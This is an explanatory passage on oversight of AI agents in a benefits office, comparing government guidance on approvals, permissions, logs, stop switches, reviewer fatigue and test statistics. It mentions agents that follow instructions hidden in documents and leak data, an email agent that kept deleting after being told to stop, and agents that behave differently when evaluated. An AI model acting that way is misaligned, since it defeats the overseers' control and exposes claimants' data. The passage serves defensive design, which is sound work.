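Guidance elsewhere deals less with agents than with who is responsible for a text. England's guidance for judges, revised in October 2025, holds them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using AI chatbots for legal research. An amendment to one US state's court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule directly targets invented citations, but it would not stop an agent from missing a deadline or filing a document nobody had approved. The Shenzhen guide's limits on tools and access might prevent those failures.

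The Mississippi order shows why the Shenzhen authors worry about judges as well as lawyers. It contained a non-existent appeal decision, invented extracts from the disputed law and statements from people who did not exist. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said the draft should never have entered the court record. The appeal court disagreed about their importance, set aside the later injunction and sent the case to a different judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Judges were already responsible for their orders under an existing rule, but nobody read this one properly before the court issued it.

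The EU AI Act instead classifies AI used in courts by what it does. AI that helps judges research the law or apply it to facts is high-risk, with the same postponed duties as AI for benefit decisions. AI for purely administrative tasks is not high-risk if it does not affect how a court handles individual cases. Serving documents, which may look administrative, can affect a case. If an agent serves a claim at an old address, the court could rule against someone who never knew about the claim.

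## Which safeguards act on which failure

A lawyer who has to sign a filing may catch an invented citation, but the signature does nothing about a missed deadline. Other safeguards also address only some failures. The table shows what seven common safeguards do about each of the four failures when they work as designed.

| Safeguard | Misread instruction | Off-procedure action | Data breach | Unauthorised operation |
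|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated plan before action | Prevents, if the manager spots the error | Prevents, if the plan shows the missing step | Usually nothing | Prevents only what the agent already plans to do |
| Least privilege | Nothing within the agent's remit | Nothing, if the lawful step needs the same permission | Limits what the agent can reveal | Prevents |
| Procedure enforced in software | Limits, by blocking unlawful steps | Prevents, for conditions a program can check | Nothing | Prevents, if an officer's decision is a condition |
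| Approval step | Prevents, if the request shows the effect | Prevents, if it shows the dates and evidence | Prevents, if the approver reads the whole message | Prevents, for actions that need approval |
| Reversible actions | Limits | Limits | Nothing, once someone has read the data | Limits |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Detects | Detects | Detects, if the log holds the message | Detects |
| Stop switch | Limits | Limits | Limits further disclosure | Limits |

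Only the approval step can prevent all four failures, and it depends on the approver noticing the problem.

### Before the agent acts

IMDA suggests telling an agent to summarise its understanding of a request and ask for clarification before it starts. If the benefits-office agent proposed to "mark 400 reviews complete", the manager would see that it had misread "clear". A plan is less useful against a data breach, because "answer the landlord's letter" doesn't show that the reply will mention a hospital stay. It also can't cover what the agent will do if a system refuses a request halfway through. IMDA also suggests prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, but an agent that has misread "clear" as "empty the list" will find that they match.

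Least privilege does not stop an agent from acting on a misread instruction if the action is within its permissions. The agent needs permission to change a case's status because its job is to move cases forward, and that permission also lets it wrongly mark all 400 reviews complete. Removing its access to payments would prevent an unauthorised suspension but not this mistake.

Narrow permissions work best against unauthorised operations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend issuing credentials only when an agent needs them for a high-impact action, and checking the agent's rights again at every request. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The benefits manager can't suspend payments, so under this rule her agent couldn't either.

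Limiting an agent's permissions can also contain a data breach. The Government of Canada describes a monitoring agent that follows instructions hidden in a document and exposes sensitive information. In the safer version, the agent reads only plain text from approved sources and can do little more than add a tag, create an alert or send a document for review. Converting a document to plain text removes links and hidden programs, but not instructions written in ordinary words. If the agent follows such instructions, it can't easily leak the document, because external sharing is off by default.

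Software can enforce a procedure regardless of what the agent has understood. The register could keep a case at "notice sent" until fourteen days after the letter program confirms that the notice went out. IMDA considers such built-in sequences more robust than telling the agent to follow a procedure. They also block some results of misread instructions, such as completing a review without an officer's decision, although the agent would still be pursuing the wrong goal.

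### After the agent has acted

Making an agent's actions reversible helps least with data breaches. An officer can reopen a case that the agent closed by mistake, but if the agent sends confidential information to a landlord, she can't undo the disclosure once he has read it.

Logs don't prevent failures by themselves, and they help detect failures only if someone reads them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. That approval step would have given someone a chance to stop the insider who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs.

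A stop switch helps only after someone notices the problem, while a rate limit reduces the harm done before then. Suppose an agent is sending 240 wrongly worded letters, one every ten seconds. If an officer notices after half an hour, 180 have gone. With a limit of twenty an hour, only ten would have gone. The Government of Canada recommends such limits, along with a stop switch outside the agent itself. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop, which shows why the switch should be separate.

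### The benefits office with safeguards in place

On Monday the manager again types "clear the overdue reviews by Friday". This time the agent replies that it plans to send 240 missing notices and pass 160 files to the designated officer. She confirms the plan and tells the agent to leave appeals alone, so it does not misread the instruction.

The register holds the 240 cases until their reply periods end. The agent can't suspend anyone's payment, because its account no longer has that permission.

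The office also changes how the agent requests missing pay records. In the original example, the agent emailed a claimant's medical report to her former employer. Now it can only choose a standard letter, and the letter program fills in the claimant's name and dates of employment. IMDA describes a payroll agent with a similar design at the company Terminal 3. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the system, and the agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons the system flagged a case.

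One failure still gets through. One of the 160 files belongs to the claimant who phoned on the twelfth day to say that her daughter would write. A clerk saved a note of the call, but the agent leaves it out of its summary and the officer suspends her payment.

Every safeguard has worked as designed. The plan was right, the dates were correct, and a person with authority made the decision. The log records that the agent opened the phone note, but nobody reads the log until the claimant complains. The officer can restore the payment that day, but the claimant's rent may already be late.

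This is an off-procedure action, because the procedure requires someone to consider the file and any reply before the decision. The software could check the dates but not whether a phone call counts as a reply. It could still block a suspension while the file contains a note that no officer has opened.

### What the approver sees

The officer approved the suspension because of what she saw in the request. The table compares that request with one the office's software could assemble from its own records.

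| | Agent's request | Request from the office's records |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sent | Letter program sent it on 3 August |
| Reply | None received | Phone note of 15 August, not opened by an officer |
| Evidence | Reviewed | Three documents, none opened by an officer |
| Confidence | 97% | Not shown |

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, and adding useful data such as the action's risk or a confidence score. An officer with 160 files can't read long logs. But a short request leaves things out, and if the agent writes it, the agent chooses what to omit. A high confidence score might discourage her from opening the file, and agents given incomplete instructions in tests have been confident in wrong beliefs.

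Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, explains complex commands in plain language and points out side effects. For a database backup, it tells the user that the original data will not change. An engineer who doubts the explanation can compare it with the command. The benefits officer likewise needs to be able to check the summary against the original phone note, which should be one click away.

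IMDA also suggests matching the form of approval to the action. A yes or no may be enough for routine database access, while a reviewer might edit a complex plan or have to justify a high-risk decision in writing. Having to write down why a payment should stop could make the officer open the file, unless she just copies the agent's summary.

### How many requests a person can judge

In its guide, the Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent needs, who will do it, and how they will deal with fatigue. Neither this guide nor IMDA's advice on human oversight specifies how many requests a person can judge in an hour.

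An officer who spends five minutes on each file needs more than thirteen hours to judge 160 files. If she has only Friday afternoon, she has about ninety seconds per file, which is enough time to approve them all but not to read many medical reports.

A more reliable agent can lead to more wrong decisions if the officer checking its work becomes less careful. IMDA describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has worked well before. In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 5% of its recommendations wrong and the officer catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of cases end in a wrong decision. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong, but the officer relaxes and catches only 40% of the errors, the rate rises to 1.2%. An office therefore can't judge the combined system by testing only the agent.

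People sometimes approve things they have not checked, as did the lawyers who signed briefs with invented citations and the Australian tax officer who let a letter go out unread. Microsoft's testers got past reviewers by wearing them down with requests. These cases don't show how often an ordinary reviewer misses an error or how quickly attention falls during a day of approvals, so an office would have to measure both itself.

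IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few mistakes. The office could distinguish the two by adding some deliberately wrong requests that can't take effect. If the officer caught 12 out of 20, her estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. This estimate is rough, but it would be better evidence of how well she checks requests than her signature is.

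Asking for fewer approvals is another way to protect reviewers' attention. Dayos, a company that sells business software agents, scored its own IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, directly with the requester, and a reviewer later audits a sample. An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA's account gives no error rates, so readers can't judge from it how safe this arrangement is.

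The Australian Signals Directorate says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent could still ask extra questions when it is unsure. IMDA advises refusing the action as a safe default if the officer is away, so the suspension would wait for her.

### Oversight designed for occasional review

Public bodies often do much of their checking before a system goes live. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined how well this approach suits agents. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal).

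The officials described separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility, which can veto a project. Project teams consult these units at specific points, such as when they start a project, use a new type of data or add a feature. The organisations generally do not treat oversight as a continuing process after approval. Relations with these units can also be adversarial, and some interviewees said they reduced a project's scope before showing it to them.

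This arrangement fits agents poorly because an agent can behave in a new way without triggering a review. A claimant's letter might lead the benefits agent to combine two tools in a way nobody tested, even though its features and data sources have not changed. Sending every unusual action to a separate unit would not work either. Schmitz and colleagues say the cost of communication between operational and oversight units is already prohibitive, and agents would generate far more events.

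They propose moving day-to-day oversight to the departments that use the agents, with central coordination and some central checks. The central checks matter because an agent may influence the judgement of the staff who work with it. They also make three proposals for the design of oversight tools:

- Technical specialists and subject experts should be able to use the tools separately, because public bodies usually divide their work that way.
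- Non-technical officials who supervise agents should help design the screens they use. For example, an alert should say "phone note not read" instead of giving an error code.
- The tools should allow for old computer systems and paper records, and pass a case to a person when automated oversight is not enough.

In the interviews, officials also said that staff outside digital units already have heavy workloads and often see supervising imperfect tools as another burden. If the benefits officer becomes the agent's daily supervisor but keeps all her cases, she will have even less time for each approval, so the proposal can work only if the office gives her time to supervise.

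The researchers acknowledge that six interviews are limited evidence. They recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so the group was probably more interested in AI than most officials. The findings are about existing digital projects, so the claim that agents will intensify the same problems is an inference. It is plausible, because an approval given in March can't cover a phone note that the agent overlooks in August.

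### What governments advise

The Government of Canada bases its advice on two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means tight limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, with a visible label such as "draft only". Recoverability means that staff can pause the agent and quickly return to a safe state, using a log that the agent can't change. If an agent misreads an instruction, bounded autonomy limits what it can do in pursuit of the wrong goal and recoverability helps staff repair the result, although neither corrects the misreading itself.

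In June 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. The addendum requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and to define the order of tasks. It says agencies "should" build approvals into the software so that agents can't bypass them, but doesn't require it. In a benefits office, defining the order of steps offers little protection if the agent can skip the approval between them.

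| Source | Suitable work | When a person is involved | Stopping and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Best in tightly scoped internal work, starting with low-risk tasks | Before the agent changes records or sends anything, unless the effect is minor and easy to reverse | Stop switch outside the agent; recovery plan |
| DTA | Data security must suit the level of autonomy | A person approves steps, or watches and intervenes | Stop switches and a return to the last safe state |
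| IMDA | Depends on a risk assessment | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Ways to take the agent offline and contain the damage |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Before high-impact actions | Return to an earlier version known to work |

The 240 notices show how these approaches differ. Canada's advice calls for a review before the notices go out. IMDA does too, because it lists sending communications among irreversible actions. The DTA's standard also allows a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the agent runs by itself while someone watches, although the standard mentions human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. If the agent sends a notice every ten seconds, the person watching can limit the number of wrong notices but probably can't prevent the first. Under the five-nation advice, the agent would not work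 with these files at all, because they contain medical reports and other sensitive information.

### Low-risk tasks and the wish to use agents in casework

That restriction conflicts with what some of the same governments hope to do with agents. A month after the five-nation guidance, the DTA (2026) announced its addendum and gave examples that included collecting data for compliance reviews and assembling information so that staff can approve service applications efficiently. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security co-wrote the five-nation guidance, but the Government of Canada suggests in its own guide using agents to check incoming applications against eligibility rules. eGovAU's *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026) reports that Google and the Singapore government have tested agents that help people with social assistance applications.

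Having the agent only gather information while an official makes every decision would not fully reconcile these positions, because the task would still be sensitive. An agent that checks whether a claim contains a medical report may have to read the report, and it can then disclose what it read.

The argument for the strict advice is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. The Australian Signals Directorate says that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. On this view, an office should start by using agents where a mistake would do little harm, and wait for better evaluation methods before giving an agent access to claimants' files.

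Keeping agents out of all casework also has drawbacks. Agents may save the most time in the repetitive, high-volume work that the DTA has in mind. A claimant who waits three months for a decision can fall behind on her rent even if no software has made a mistake. The five-nation guidance doesn't weigh that harm against the risks of using an agent. This is understandable in advice from cyber security agencies, but a benefits office needs to consider both.

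As a middle course, the office could use an agent that sees only case numbers, notice dates and status codes. The agent could find the 240 cases with no notice and have the letter program send the standard letter, without opening a file. It would have no medical details to reveal and no replies to overlook. This would still fall short of the five-nation advice, because a list of benefit claims is personal data and the notices affect people's legal position.

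Under the DTA's standard, an agency must not move beyond early design or experiments until it has assessed its data quality, governance and security as fit for the agent's level of autonomy. This requirement does not define how much testing is enough.

### What testing can establish

Suppose the office tests its agent on n independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

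(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 20,000 files | Time to check the runs at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 8 hours |
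| 300 | 1% | 200 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 2,500 hours |

A supplier that claims fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 clean runs to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. If the supplier changes the agent to fix that failure, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

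The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If their check catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. This is a concern if an AI model does the checking, because some AI judges missed many failures in the customer-service tests.

Repeating the same cases does little to reveal failures in other situations. An office could reach 30,000 runs by testing 300 cases a hundred times each, but it would have tested only 300 situations, which might not include a claimant in hospital or a daughter writing on her mother's behalf. Failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, so even a large number of runs can miss them if the range of cases is small.

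Testing a software restriction takes far fewer runs. IMDA suggests trying prohibited actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work. If the payment system rejects a request because the agent's account lacks a permission, it will reject the thousandth attempt for the same reason. Testers still have to try every route, because one missing check, as in the Melbourne gym's software, can let the agent through.

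### Why test conditions may not match use

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like the ones tested. Practice files are often tidier than real ones, with typed letters, complete addresses and one claimant per file. Size can also matter, as it apparently did for Yue's email agent. The DTA calls for evaluating agents together with their surroundings, including data sources, connected systems and the rules that limit them.

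The Australian Signals Directorate warns that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. It also says that agents may behave differently during evaluation. For example, an agent might follow the rules more carefully for a claimant called "Test Person 14" than for a real one. Tests also differ from real use because attackers can keep rewriting a letter until it works.

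A gradual launch gives better evidence. The benefits office could start with 300 real cases and have an officer check each one against the original file before anything takes effect. If she finds no errors, the failure rate for similar cases is probably below 1%. There could still be up to four wrong files among the 400 overdue reviews, so she would have to keep checking suspensions by hand.

The result also goes out of date when the agent changes. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess the risks if an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or if the law changes. A new version of the model also requires a reassessment, because the 300 clean cases came from the old version.
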